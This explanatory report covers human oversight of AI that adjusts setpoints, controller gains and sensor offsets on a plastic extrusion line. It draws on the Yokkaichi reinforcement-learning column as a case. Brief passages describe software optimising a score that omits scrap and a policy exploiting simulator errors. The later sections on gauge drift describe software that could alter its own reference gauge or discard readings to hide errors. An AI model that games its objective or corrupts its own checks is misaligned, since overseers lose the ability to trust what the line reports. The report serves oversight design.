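# Human oversight of AI that changes machine settings on production lines

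## What does it mean for a production line to change its own settings?

A production line is a series of machines that turns raw material into finished product. Its settings are the adjustable values that govern how each machine runs, such as temperature, speed or the correction applied to a sensor. For most of the history of automation, people chose those values. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which engineers tune timers, counters and control loops on site, and the controller then performs a largely fixed task until somebody reprograms it.

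Software that learns from data has begun to take over part of the job of choosing machine settings. Some programs recommend a new value, some enter it themselves, and some rearrange how the machines work together. Human oversight of such software means that people limit what it may change, approve or reject its proposals, and step in when it goes wrong. The right form of oversight depends a good deal on which value is changing, so choosing it takes some knowledge of how a line works.

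### A line that makes a plastic strip

Plastic extrusion is a convenient example because the product can be judged largely by a single number. A line might make a profile, which is a continuous strip of constant cross-section, such as a window seal. The strip should be 20.00 mm wide, and the customer accepts anything from 19.80 to 20.20 mm. A turning screw pushes plastic pellets through a heated barrel, where they melt. The melt leaves through a shaped opening, the die, then passes through a sizing tool and a water bath, which fix its shape as it cools. A powered puller at the far end, the haul-off, draws the strip along at a steady speed, and a laser gauge measures its width along the way.

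Newey's *Getting critical on extrusion* explains that the width of the strip depends on how accurately the extruder delivers melt, how fast the strip cools and how fast the haul-off draws it. Yang and Lee's *Multivariable Feedforward Control of Profile Extrusion* points out that a profile can miss its dimensions even when the die is right, because the plastic varies from lot to lot and operating conditions shift. A person or a control system therefore has to keep correcting the line. Plastics Engineering's *Precision Production* (2023) advises watching the average and spread of the measurements and changing the process before the product goes outside its limits.

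### The layers of control

The smallest unit of automation is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller works out a response from the measurement and a target, called the setpoint, and an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, acts on the process. Each heating zone of the extruder's barrel has its own loop. In the barrels that Paulson Training's *Extrusion* describes, the controller switches on a cooling blower when the zone reaches an upper setpoint.

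Many controllers use a formula known as PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

Here e is the gap between the setpoint and the measurement, and u is the command sent to the heater. The first term responds to the current gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how quickly the gap is changing. An engineer chooses the three K values, called gains, which weight these terms. Nothing in the formula learns, but it works well. SPE Extrusion Division's *Profile Extruder Specifications* (2000) reports that PID instruments can hold a barrel's temperature to within one degree Fahrenheit.

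NIST describes nested control loops, in which one loop determines the setpoint of another. For example, the motor drive on the haul-off holds a set speed, while a slower loop calculates that speed from the width gauge reading. Supervisory software like this chooses setpoints and sends them to the controllers. A learning program fits naturally at this level because it can choose the setpoints without changing the fast loops. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for polymer lines in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*. One model predicts part dimensions from signals such as barrel temperature and screw speed, and a second model, trained against the first, outputs setpoints. They all work for Liveline Technologies, which sells the system, so the paper is a vendor's account of its own product.

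The production-management system is higher still, and keeps the recipes, the schedule and the records. Engineers commonly number these layers using the ISA-95 standard, which the OPC Foundation's *4.2.3 ISA-95* summarises. Level 0 is the physical process, Level 1 is the sensors and actuators, and Level 2 is the controllers, which respond in fractions of a second. Level 3 is production management, including quality and maintenance, on timescales from seconds to days. Level 4 is business planning.

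AI already has uses on most of these layers. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, groups these uses by similar layers, numbered slightly differently. Some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies. Further up, predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble and make recommendations to operators. CISA notes that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are typically used in the business layers at the top, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

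The safety system is separate from all this. As NIST describes it, it has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. It is often fully independent of the ordinary controls, so that their failure cannot disable it, although some newer designs let the two communicate. Full systems of this type are mostly found in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. Machine lines have a simpler counterpart, the interlock, a protective function that stops or blocks a machine whatever the process software commands. The trade magazine Plastics Technology describes haul-offs, or pullers, that run inside fully enclosed safety cabinets. An interlock on the cabinet door would stop the puller, or slow it to a crawl, when somebody opens the door.

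### Calibrating, adjusting, retuning, reconfiguring

People on a shop floor may say "recalibrate" for almost any of the changes that follow. The differences matter for oversight.

Calibration, strictly, is a comparison. JCGM, the international committee that keeps the vocabulary of measurement, defines it in two steps: first establish how an instrument's indications relate to known reference values, then use that relation to turn an indication into a measurement result. Put a steel block of exactly 20.00 mm in the width gauge, and suppose the display shows 20.06. That is a calibration, or at least one point of it, and the gauge is just as it was before. Changing the gauge so that it shows 20.00 is a further act, adjustment. JCGM's entry *adjustment of a measuring system* warns against confusing the two, makes calibration a precondition of adjustment, and adds that the instrument usually needs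 calibrating again afterwards. Jester, in *Calibration vs. Adjustment*, gives the practical reason for the order: the "as found" reading records how the instrument was performing before anyone touched it. An adjustment without that reading destroys the evidence of how wrong the gauge had been. (Extrusion has a trap of its own here, since the trade also calls the sizing tool a calibrator and its work calibration.)

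Adjusting a setpoint gives a controller a new target, such as a barrel temperature of 193 °C instead of 190 °C. Retuning changes the gains in the PID formula, which determine how the controller moves the process towards the same target. A badly tuned loop may creep towards its setpoint for an hour, or overshoot and oscillate around it, even though every target value on the screen looks correct.

Reconfiguration changes which machines do what, in what order or with what program. In a small example from Liu and colleagues, an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps by itself, wrote the control program for a sorting conveyor. It then rewrote the program when the conveyor had to carry several types of product instead of one. Nobody intervened after submitting the instructions. The demonstration had no physical conveyor, and three coloured lights stood in for the motor, the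 sensor and the robot arm. It therefore shows that an agent can produce and install such a program, but gives little evidence of how one would behave in a factory.

Of all these acts, adjusting a sensor is the odd one out, because it alters what every other check sees. A little algebra makes the point. Let w be the true width of the strip, b the gauge's own error and c the offset, the correction that somebody has entered to cancel that error. The reading is then

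r = w + b + c

and it is right only when c = −b. The width loop knows nothing of w. It changes the haul-off speed until r equals 20.00, which leaves the true width at

w = 20.00 − (b + c).

Suppose the offset is 0.25 mm too high. The loop settles with the display at 20.00 mm, but the strip is 19.75 mm wide, below the customer's limit. An alarm on the same reading stays silent, the quality chart looks excellent, and a model trained on the data learns that these conditions make good product. Gu and colleagues list sensor miscalibration among the causes of corrupted data in their plants. A wrong speed setpoint, by contrast, shows up on the gauge within minutes. Catching a wrong offset requires a reference from outside the loop. Someone can put the 20.00 mm steel block back in the gauge, which would now show 20.25, or measure a cut piece of the strip with a hand micrometer. CISA gives similar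 but more general advice, recommending that staff be trained to validate AI output with alternative sensors, including their own senses.

### From advice to automatic change

In advisory mode, the software proposes a change and a person enters or accepts it. In closed-loop mode, the software applies its own changes without prior approval. Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly, for any system whose output feeds back to its input, including the barrel heater controls that have been in use for decades. In this report, the term applies only when the software, rather than a person, chooses the setpoint.

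The distinction between closed-loop and advisory modes is older than AI. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *11. Thickness gauges* describes two versions of the gauge used on lines that extrude flat plastic sheet. The simpler version corrects the average thickness itself by changing the speed of the extruder or the rolls, but it only shows the operator how the thickness varies across the sheet, and the operator corrects that variation. The full version also corrects the variation itself, by adjusting the heating bolts on the die. One instrument can be in closed-loop mode for one setting and advisory mode for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether a whole line is "autonomous".

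There are steps before and after plain advice. In the step before, the system proposes changes that nobody makes. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) runs a controller alongside the record of a real production batch. At each moment, the controller receives the recorded state and computes what it would have done, but the next state also comes from the record, whatever the controller proposed. The paper calls this "advisor mode", although no operator receives any advice. The method tests proposals on real data at no risk to the plant, but it cannot show what would have happened if somebody had acted on them.

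Once an AI does more than advise, the person's role shrinks in steps. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI in energy systems, distinguishes these steps by where human review occurs in the control loop. If a person must approve every cycle, the loop can run only as fast as people decide, which takes hours or days. If a person checks only at predetermined points in a plan, the loop can run in minutes to hours. If the software makes commitments that nobody can withdraw, people can only audit them afterwards. *On the Loop* (Fagan, 2022) uses two terms common in manufacturing. A person "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" supervises a system that needs no prior approval.

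A plant can limit what the software does in closed-loop mode. It can confine the software to an operating envelope, the range of settings within which the process has proved safe and makes good product. It can also keep a fallback controller, a simpler and proven one that takes over when needed. Gu and colleagues report that in Liveline's system, a PID controller runs continuously in parallel with the learned policy. It takes over if the policy is unavailable, if the policy outputs values beyond its range, or if an operator overrides the policy by rejecting or replacing its change. Gu and colleagues write both that the policy "recommends" setpoints and that it controls the process. Vendors' language is often loose in this way, so the word "recommend" doesn't show whether a person has to approve a change.

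Most industrial AI is still closer to advising than to controlling machines. Liu and colleagues describe today's AI as an auxiliary to conventional control, though they would like that to change. The trade publication TechTarget finds that industrial agents mostly coordinate work and recommend actions. For now, CISA advises operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices them.

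### The people around the line

The phrase "a human in the loop" does not specify which human. The operator runs the line during a shift, watches the screens and is usually the first to see trouble. The process engineer works out the recipe and the operating envelope. Quality staff decide whether the product meets its specification, and maintenance staff repair the machines and often look after the instruments. The safety engineer specifies the guards, interlocks and limits that protect people. The system supplier, outside the plant, built the machine or the software and may know things about it that nobody on site does. CISA wants plant owners to agree in advance on the responsibilities of the AI's manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator who joins the parts together. It also wants suppliers to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice.

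These people have different authority over different settings, even where the control screen would let any of them enter a new value. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from language models, includes role-based authority among the conditions that decide whether a recommendation is acceptable, along with safety functions, operating procedures and sensor quality. It also requires the proposed action to be judged separately from the diagnosis behind it. A program may be right that the strip is getting narrower and still propose a remedy that the operator on duty is not authorized to accept.

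### Four settings

Four settings on the extrusion line show how much can hang on the difference.

The first is barrel temperature. Plastics Technology's *To Troubleshoot Profile Extrusion First Get to Know All the Variables* explains that a change in operating conditions alters how the melt flows, which changes the dimensions of the strip. SPE Extrusion Division's *Further Comments on Barrel Profiles* estimates that a 5% gain in rate on a large extruder yields an extra 700,000 pounds of product a year. It also warns that many plants have adjusted their barrel temperatures to increase output, but the product was off-spec. A bad temperature setting produces scrap, which shows up on the gauge.

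Line speed acts more directly. If the extruder delivers melt at a constant rate, pulling the strip 2% faster makes its cross-section about 2% smaller. If width and thickness shrink in proportion, the width falls by about 1%, from 20.00 to 19.80 mm, exactly the lower limit. This calculation leaves out the sizing tool, which would resist some of the change, but it shows roughly how small the margin is. As before, a bad value produces visible scrap, and slowing the haul-off corrects the width.

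The width-gauge offset produces hidden scrap, because strip that is too narrow is recorded as acceptable. The first person to find out may be a customer whose window does not seal, and by then there could be weeks of defective strip in the warehouse.

The last is the speed limit that applies when a guard is open. Workers sometimes have to reach into the haul-off to thread a new strip or clear a jam, and with the guard open the machine may only run very slowly. If the limit is too high, someone can lose a hand in the puller. Measuring the product won't reveal the error, because the limit doesn't affect the width, so a wrong value can remain for months without causing harm until somebody reaches in.

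These four settings are all numbers in a controller's memory, and software with the right permissions could change any of them with the same command. Who should decide each setting, and which, if any, may the software change without human approval?

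## How does a machine decide that a setting should change, and how can it be wrong?

Who should decide a setting depends partly on how the software calculates the new value. Some methods use a line of arithmetic that an engineer can redo on paper. Others pass the readings through a neural network with thousands of parameters, and nobody can say exactly why it produced a particular value. The methods also fail in different ways, and some of the failures look like good control.

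### Correcting from one run to the next

Run-to-run control changes a setting between one run and the next. A run may be a batch, a silicon wafer, or a length of strip long enough for the extrusion line to settle. The controller assumes a straight-line relation between the setting and the result:

y = α + β·u

Here u is the haul-off speed, in percent above normal, and y is the measured width. The gain β is the change in width for each 1% increase in speed. By the rough estimate used earlier, pulling 1% faster narrows the strip by 0.1 mm, so β is −0.1. Everything else that affects the width, such as a new lot of plastic, goes into α.

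An engineer estimates the gain once, from trials; call that estimate g. Since α wanders, the controller estimates it again after every run. Wang and He, two chemical engineers, give the usual procedure in two steps:

a[n] = ω·(y[n] − g·u[n]) + (1 − ω)·a[n−1]

u[n+1] = (T − a[n]) / g

The first step subtracts the effect of the setting from the measured width and blends the remainder with the previous estimate of α. The second step finds the setting that would hit the target T if the new estimate were right. With a weight ω of 0.3, the latest run counts for 30% of the estimate, the run before it for 21%, and the one before that for about 15%. Because the weights shrink exponentially with each earlier run, the method is called an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA.

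Suppose the line is running at normal speed with a = 20.00, and the gauge shows 20.10 mm. The new estimate is 0.3 × 20.10 + 0.7 × 20.00 = 20.03, so the controller speeds up the haul-off by 0.3%. That removes 0.03 mm of the 0.10 mm excess. As long as g is right, the controller corrects a fraction ω of the latest deviation.

Chip makers use this controller widely, which Wang and He attribute partly to its stability, simplicity and robustness. Ingolfsson and Sachs (1993), in *Stability and Sensitivity of an EWMA Controller*, showed that a simple condition on the weight and the estimated gain keeps the process stable even when it drifts or wanders. For one setting that takes full effect within a run, the condition follows from the two equations above. Each run multiplies the remaining deviation by 1 − ωβ/g, so the deviation dies away only if ωβ/g lies between 0 and 2. This allows for large errors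 in the estimated gain. At ω = 0.3, the width would still settle if the true gain were six times the estimate. But if g has the wrong sign, no positive weight will make the deviation die away.

### The cost of correcting too much

A stable controller can still make the product worse by reacting to random variation. On a line with nothing wrong, the width might scatter at random around 20.00 mm with variance s², with each run independent of the last. A reading of 20.10 mm then doesn't help predict the next run, so the best response is to leave the speed alone.

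Now let somebody correct a fraction k of every deviation. Write x for the shift that past corrections have introduced into the average width, and ε for the random scatter. The deviation on the gauge is x + ε, so after the next correction the shift becomes

x′ = x − k(x + ε) = (1 − k)x − kε

After a while the variance of x, call it V, stops changing. Because x and ε are independent,

V = (1 − k)²V + k²s², which gives V = k·s²/(2 − k)

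The width varies through both x and ε, so its total variance is

s² + k·s²/(2 − k) = 2s²/(2 − k)

Correcting the whole deviation each time (k = 1) doubles the variance, while correcting 30% of it (k = 0.3) adds about 18%. The variance grows without limit as k approaches 2, which is also the boundary in the stability condition.

The effect on scrap is larger than it appears from those figures. If the customer's limits are three standard deviations either side of the target and the scatter follows the normal curve, about 0.3% of runs fall outside the limits when the line is left alone. That rises to about 0.6% with k = 0.3 and 3.4% with k = 1.

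The statistician W. Edwards Deming made the same point with a funnel. Marbles dropped through a fixed funnel above a target land in a cluster. Moving the funnel after each drop to make up for the last miss (k = 1) spreads the cluster. *Exponentially weighted moving average and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control* shows this in theory and by simulation. It also recounts that Walter Shewhart developed the control chart after managers at a Western Electric plant realised that adjustments often made matters worse.

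Those managers were worried about people, but the derivation applies whether a person or software makes the correction. An operator who corrects the full deviation after every reading does more damage than software set to k = 0.3. Asking a person to approve each correction wouldn't help much, because each one looks like a sensible response to a real deviation. The harm appears only when someone compares the spread over many runs.

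Feedback is useful, however, when a process drifts, as many do. If the width moves by d each run, a controller that corrects a fraction k of the error each time settles at a distance d/k from the target. With a drift of 0.01 mm per run, k = 0.3 leaves an error of 0.033 mm, and k = 0.1 leaves 0.10 mm. A small weight k that suits a stable line is therefore too slow for a drifting one. *Some properties of EWMA feedback quality adjustment schemes* (2001) derives the best weight for a process that wanders at random while drifting. A "double" EWMA controller also estimates the drift and can remove the lag, but *Long run and transient analysis of a double exponentially weighted moving average* (1999) finds that choosing its two weights involves a trade-off between long-run variance and error in the early runs. With either controller, an engineer has to judge how the process drifts before choosing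 the weights, and that judgement can become outdated.

### Predicting quality from indirect sensors

Run-to-run control needs a measurement of what it controls. The width of a strip is easy to measure, but a plant may have to wait hours for a laboratory to report the purity of a chemical or the strength of a plastic. A soft sensor uses a model to estimate the missing quantity from readings that are always available.

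To build one, engineers match past laboratory results with the temperatures, pressures and flows recorded when the plant made each sample. They then fit a formula, which in the simplest case is

estimate = c₀ + c₁·temperature + c₂·pressure + c₃·flow

and feed it live readings. Each new laboratory result shows how far off the estimate was, and the engineers can add part of that error back as a correction, much as the run-to-run controller updates a.

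The idea is old. In the discussion among control engineers collected by McMillan (2024), in *Ask the Automation Pros*, Mark Darby says that neural networks have worked as soft sensors since the 1990s where the relations were strongly curved, although most soft sensors used simpler statistics. They are now becoming a stock item. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces an "AI estimation" function as a standard part of the Japanese manufacturer's plant control system, on sale from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) adds that the screen shows how much each input contributed to the estimate. (AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, and the site publishes them before any person has read them, so that detail needs confirming.)

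Such a display would help a reviewer, but it can mislead when inputs are correlated. On an extruder, screw speed and melt pressure usually rise together. A model fitted to such data can divide their effect between them in almost any proportion and still predict well, until a worn screw or a clogged filter changes how they relate. If the model has wrongly attributed the effect to pressure, a controller that acts on the estimate may lower the pressure without improving the product. McMillan lists correlated inputs among the problems he has had with neural networks, along with the difficulty of looking inside them.

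### Searching for better settings

Sometimes nobody knows what the target setting should be. Bayesian optimisation is a way of searching for it when each trial is expensive, for instance an hour of production. Engineers choose a score, such as metres of good strip per hour, and a permitted range for each setting. After a few trials, the program fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process. For any untried setting x, the model gives an expected score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near past trials and large far from them. The program then proposes the setting with the highest value of a formula such as

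μ(x) + κ·σ(x)

The plant runs the trial, the program adds the result to its data, and the cycle repeats. With a larger κ, the program searches further into settings that nobody has tried.

Suppose the model predicts an output of 400 metres an hour at a barrel temperature of 190 °C, give or take 5, and 390 at 205 °C, give or take 20. With κ = 1, adding the uncertainty to the prediction gives 405 and 410, so the program proposes 205 °C even though the predicted output is lower. The proposal is an experiment that may produce an hour of scrap, and anyone who approves it as an improvement has misunderstood it. The person approving such a change needs to see both the predicted output and its uncertainty.

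Trials also take place at different times. If a new lot of plastic arrives between the sixth trial and the seventh, the model may attribute the plastic's effect to the temperature. Repeating an earlier setting would reveal the error, but it takes another trial, and McMillan observes that plants are increasingly unwilling to change setpoints or flows for planned experiments.

### Learning by trial and reward

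Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that takes in the current state of the process and returns an action, such as a valve position. During training the policy acts, a simulator works out the next state, and a reward function gives the result a score. The algorithm then alters the policy so as to raise the expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Because the total runs into the future, the policy can accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, which the run-to-run controller above has no means of doing.

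For a vessel that should hold a steady level on little steam, an engineer might write the reward as

r = −(level error)² − λ·(steam used)

The number λ sets how much unsteadiness counts as equal to a tonne of steam. Data cannot determine it, because it is a choice about the plant's priorities. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed Yokogawa's algorithm with the company, calls reward design the key to the method.

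An untrained policy makes very bad decisions, so engineers normally train it on a simulator. The policy in Liveline's system for polymer lines was also trained on a model. A policy trained this way can learn to exploit errors in the simulator, scoring well there with moves that would fail on the real plant.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

A policy of this kind has moved valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. Almost everything public about the case comes from Yokogawa, which sells the software, and from the plant's owner (JSR during the first trial, ENEOS Materials since April 2022).

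The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. To save steam, operators had to use as much waste heat as possible while holding the liquid level steady. They adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored Control Global article on a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Rain or snow could disrupt the column. Neither PID loops nor advanced process control, which uses a predictive model to choose setpoints for them, had automated the job. Sakura's team picked the column for that reason and did not change the loops that already worked.

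The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy on it. They compared the policy's output with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data, asking veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. For six months, Sakura says, operators reviewed the recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The engineers retrained the policy if they couldn't explain its behaviour or if the energy saving was unclear. The policy began moving the valves itself only after these checks, and did so for 35 consecutive days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

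Sakura said the AI model was never the only safety barrier. The plant kept its existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown active throughout. Fixed rules limited what the policy could do, the companies had planned their response to a malfunction, and operators could stop the policy and return to conventional control.

He reports no manual takeover and no off-spec product in those 35 days. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They evidently let it run, and it turned out well. Still, it must be hard for operators to tell whether an unfamiliar move will work or is about to fail.

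The companies say that over the following year the policy coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure doesn't cover the plant's total steam use. It also compares one column before and after, and the plant made modifications during a maintenance shutdown in between, so some of the saving may have come from those modifications.

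The companies' accounts also differ on which policy produced the year's results. The 2023 announcement says that "the same AI control model" could stay in use after the shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. Yokogawa's later account says that a new version, "with even higher stability", started in April 2022. The old version could perhaps have stayed in use, but if a new one replaced it, the year's results came from the new version, and the 35-day trial tested a slightly different one.

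ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2025) cited that adoption when it launched the next generation of its control system in June 2025. At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, Sakura said the policy had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Le Fil IA reports that the November 2026 release made this type of control a standard function, running in the same controller as the PID loops. The algorithm is also used at a larger site, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* relays preliminary savings there of 10–15% in amine (a gas-cleaning chemical) and steam.

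*AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, by Yokogawa employee Van der Bijl, cites expert estimates that up to 30% of process control loops run in manual mode, so there may be many more loops that AI could control. Yokkaichi is good evidence that a policy can do one such job for years, and somewhat weaker evidence about the size of the savings. The job was narrow, involving two valves and a level that could be up to 5% above or below its target, and the owner chose it because it suited the method.

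### Wrong objectives, misleading data and unfamiliar conditions

A program can optimise its score perfectly and still ruin the product if the score leaves something out. Suppose a plant scores its software on how much plastic it saves, as long as the average width on the gauge stays between 19.80 and 20.20 mm. Making the strip 1% smaller in width and thickness saves about 2% of the plastic, so the software gets its best score at an average of 19.80 mm. Ordinary scatter then puts half the strip below the limit. The software calculated correctly, but whoever wrote the score forgot to include a penalty for scrap. The software will also ignore wear on the machine unless the score includes it.

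Production data can mislead in a subtler way, because operators and controllers have already reacted to problems on the line. Suppose a poor lot of plastic makes the strip 0.20 mm too narrow. The operator slows the haul-off by 1%, which widens the strip by 0.10 mm but leaves it 0.10 mm too narrow. When another lot makes the strip 0.20 mm too wide, the operator speeds up the haul-off by 1%, which leaves it 0.10 mm too wide. In the records, slower running therefore goes with narrower strip. A model fitted to them gives a gain of +0.1 mm per 1% increase in speed, when the true gain is −0.1 mm.

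That is the wrong sign, the one mistake the run-to-run controller cannot recover from. With ω = 0.3, each "correction" makes the deviation 30% larger, and an error of 0.02 mm passes the customer's limit after nine runs. McMillan and Michael Taube, another contributor to the discussion, both warn about training on data from a process already under feedback control. McMillan also lists reversals in the sign of the gain among the faults he has seen in neural networks. The solution is to change the speed deliberately while holding everything else steady, but plants are reluctant to run such experiments.

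A model can also be wrong in conditions that its training data never covered. McMillan describes neural networks' behaviour there as "bizarre extrapolation". Taube points out that a model needs data from outside the desired limits to locate the "edge of the cliff", but a well-run plant seldom operates there. Replacing a pump or a valve can also suddenly make years of records misleading. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* that models trained on one machine, line or factory often perform poorly on another.

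Checking that each reading lies within its usual range catches only some cases of extrapolation. A hot barrel and a slow screw may each be familiar even if their combination is new. The problem can be managed in some applications, though. Darby recalls that polymer makers have used neural networks successfully since the mid-1990s, in hybrid models that explicitly handled extrapolation.

### The gauge that drifts

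If the gauge is accurate, most of these errors eventually show up in the measured width. If the gauge drifts, the controller masks its error, as it did with the wrong offset described earlier, but this error grows week by week.

Suppose dirt builds up on the laser gauge's window and makes the gauge read 0.02 mm higher each week. The controller compensates by pulling the strip a little faster, so the true width after t weeks is (20.00 − 0.02t) mm. The table assumes the same scatter as before, with the customer's limits three standard deviations from the target.

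| Week | Width on the screen | True average width | Haul-off speed | Strip below 19.80 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 mm | 20.00 mm | normal | 0.1% |
| 5 | 20.00 mm | 19.90 mm | +1% | 7% |
| 10 | 20.00 mm | 19.80 mm | +2% | 50% |

The haul-off speed has crept up, and an alert engineer or a good anomaly detector might notice. But what does the creep mean? Let p be the width that the line would produce at normal speed, v the extra speed in percent, and b the gauge's error. The reading is then

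r = p − 0.1v + b

The controller speeds up the haul-off if p rises because the plastic has started to swell more as it leaves the die, and it does the same if b rises because the window is dirty. The reading and the speed can be used to calculate only the sum p + b, so no model can separate p from b with those data, however much it has.

Advice from a model trained on the gauge can be worse than none. For example, a soft sensor trained on ten weeks of these readings gives the strip's width as 20.00 mm, the same as the gauge. In week ten somebody cleans the window. The gauge now correctly shows 19.80 mm, but the soft sensor still gives 20.00, so a program that compares them recommends an offset of +0.20 mm. Accepting that recommendation would bring back the original error.

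Recalibration advice therefore needs a reference that the machine does not control, such as the steel block, which reveals b regardless of changes in the plastic. A robot could put the block in place, as long as the software cannot alter the block's recorded size, discard readings it has trouble fitting, or adjust the reference to agree with the gauge. A second gauge can serve as the reference only if nobody routinely corrects it to match the first.

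How often a plant should check a gauge depends on how fast the gauge drifts. A plant that can tolerate an error of 0.04 mm would have to check this gauge every two weeks, and only earlier checks show how fast it drifts. The block is clean, dry and at room temperature, but the strip may be warm and wet when it passes the gauge, so it is still worth occasionally measuring a cooled piece by hand.

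## Which changes may a machine make without asking?

A well-tuned width controller can correct the haul-off speed unattended overnight, but software that corrects its own gauge can produce a large amount of strip that is too narrow. Permission to act alone therefore has to be more specific than "the AI may run the line". Engineers have been grading such permissions for almost fifty years, and their early scales are still in use.

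### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale comes from a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Isaksson's *The Autonomous Industrial Plant* (2019) lists its ten levels for control engineers. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts on its own. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

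Advisory mode covers levels 2 to 5, and closed-loop mode starts at level 7. Level 6 is harder to classify because the software makes the change unless the operator vetoes it in time. If the operator has five minutes to veto a change but spends ten clearing a jam, the change goes through before anyone has seen it.

A single number for the level of automation also hides which parts of the work the computer does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. On one extrusion line, a laser gauge might measure the strip and software might analyse the readings, while an operator chooses the speed and enters it. On another, a person might measure the strip by hand and type in the result, and the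 software then calculates a new speed and applies it. Both lines are partly automated, but only the operator on the first line can refuse a bad correction.

In these terms, changing the gauge offset is an action that alters the first stage, on which the other three depend. The research organisation TRL also rates the stages separately in its *Connected Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework V1.1a*, which covers construction machinery. One reason it gives is that owners can re-rate a machine after a retrofit upgrades some of its capabilities.

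*The autonomous industrial plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues, 2020) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars to process plants. Isaksson, a co-author who worked for the automation supplier ABB, summarizes people's role at each level. People are in complete control at level 0, specify setpoints at level 1 and specify their intent at level 2. They confirm the system's proposals and act as its fallback at level 3, supervise at level 4, and are absent at level 5. ABB's *5 potential levels of automation for the autonomous mine of the future* allows for extensive low-level automation at level 0, so a line with dozens of PID loops may still count as having no autonomy.

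A single level of autonomy suits a car better than a plant. Isaksson points out that a driver controls little more than speed and lane position, while a plant has dozens to hundreds of setpoints and several kinds of staff. Gamer and colleagues therefore allow different levels for engineering and operations, and within operations for the control room, maintenance and planning. A later ABB article, Isaksson and Gamer's *Autonomous systems*, describes a "one button start-up" for a Norwegian gas field that saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to ten hours. A plant can have a start-up this automated while its technicians still adjust every sensor by hand.

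Even a level for each task is too coarse for the extrusion line, since an operator might reach all four of its settings from one screen. A percentage also doesn't show which settings are automated. According to *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), the international vocabulary standard for automation defines the degree of automation as the share of functions that run automatically. Software that controls three of the four settings therefore scores 75%, whether people still control the barrel temperature or the speed limit that protects their hands.

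### Testing each setting

The alternative is to judge each setting separately. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* recommends sorting decisions by consequence, reversibility and uncertainty. For a machine setting, it helps to split these into five tests: how severe the harm could be, whether the change can be undone, how soon an error shows, how much time there is to respond, and whether anyone has validated the setting's range.

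An AI with a very good record may still need human oversight if its mistakes could be severe. In Vision Systems Design's *Balancing Autonomy and Human Oversight in Manufacturing AI*, Dijam Panigrahi of GridRaster, which sells AI for inspection, says he would let AI check an aircraft for torn seats on its own, because missing one would leave the airline with a dissatisfied customer. He would keep a person involved in checking for missing rivets, even if the AI were right about 99.9% of the time.

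How long an error goes unnoticed can matter more than its size. If a line makes 10 metres of strip a minute, a wrong speed that narrows the strip spoils 50 metres if somebody notices after five minutes. A wrong gauge offset that narrows it by the same amount spoils about 300 kilometres if nobody notices for three weeks. Restoring the old offset takes a second, but it doesn't fix the strip already on its way to customers.

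Delay is sometimes a reason to let the machine act without asking. When the strip is too narrow, every minute of waiting for approval adds another 10 metres of scrap. If harm would occur before a person could react, the plant has to rely on automatic limits or an interlock.

The last test is whether the proposed value lies within the validated operating envelope. A change that goes outside it, like the optimiser's proposal to run the barrel at 205 °C, is an experiment. A value may pass this test for only one material, since a setting that improves one product can put another out of specification.

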